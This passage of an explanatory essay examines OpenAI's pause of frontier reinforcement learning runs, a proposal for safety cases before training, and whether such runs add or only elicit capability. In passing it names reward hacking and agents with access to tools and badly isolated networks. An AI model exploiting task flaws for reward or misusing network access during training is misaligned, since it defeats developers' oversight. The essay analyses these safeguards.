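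Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those nuclear and aviation companies prepare. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models. The guidelines include not rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do.

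OpenAI described the August pause as slowing the pace of "scaling", which suggests that it expects these reinforcement learning runs to produce better models. But this doesn't show that RLHF made models more capable, for several reasons.

The runs OpenAI paused were mostly a different kind of training from RLHF. SiliconANGLE's report on the pause described reinforcement learning as a way to hone a model's reasoning, and OpenAI's account repeatedly mentions code execution, tools and internet access. InstructGPT learned from scores for single written answers and had no tools. The closest thing to RLHF in OpenAI's announcement is among the safeguards, where the company promises better reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour.

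OpenAI's reasons also had more to do with what models might do during training than with what they might learn from it. It called these runs its highest-risk work because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some uses of its models that involved no training, and in September it stopped evaluations as well. Running a model without updating its parameters can't add an ability, so a fear of added abilities can't explain those decisions. A model given tools and a badly isolated network would be just as dangerous if it had learned everything in pretraining.

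OpenAI also didn't publish how often a model succeeded, given many attempts, before and after one of these runs, which would help show whether the run added capability or only elicited it. Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI hasn't separated the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other changes between the two models.

Pauses aren't unique to this stage. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and stated that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. According to Anews, OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules. That disadvantage would exist whether the paused training was adding abilities or making old ones reliable enough to sell.
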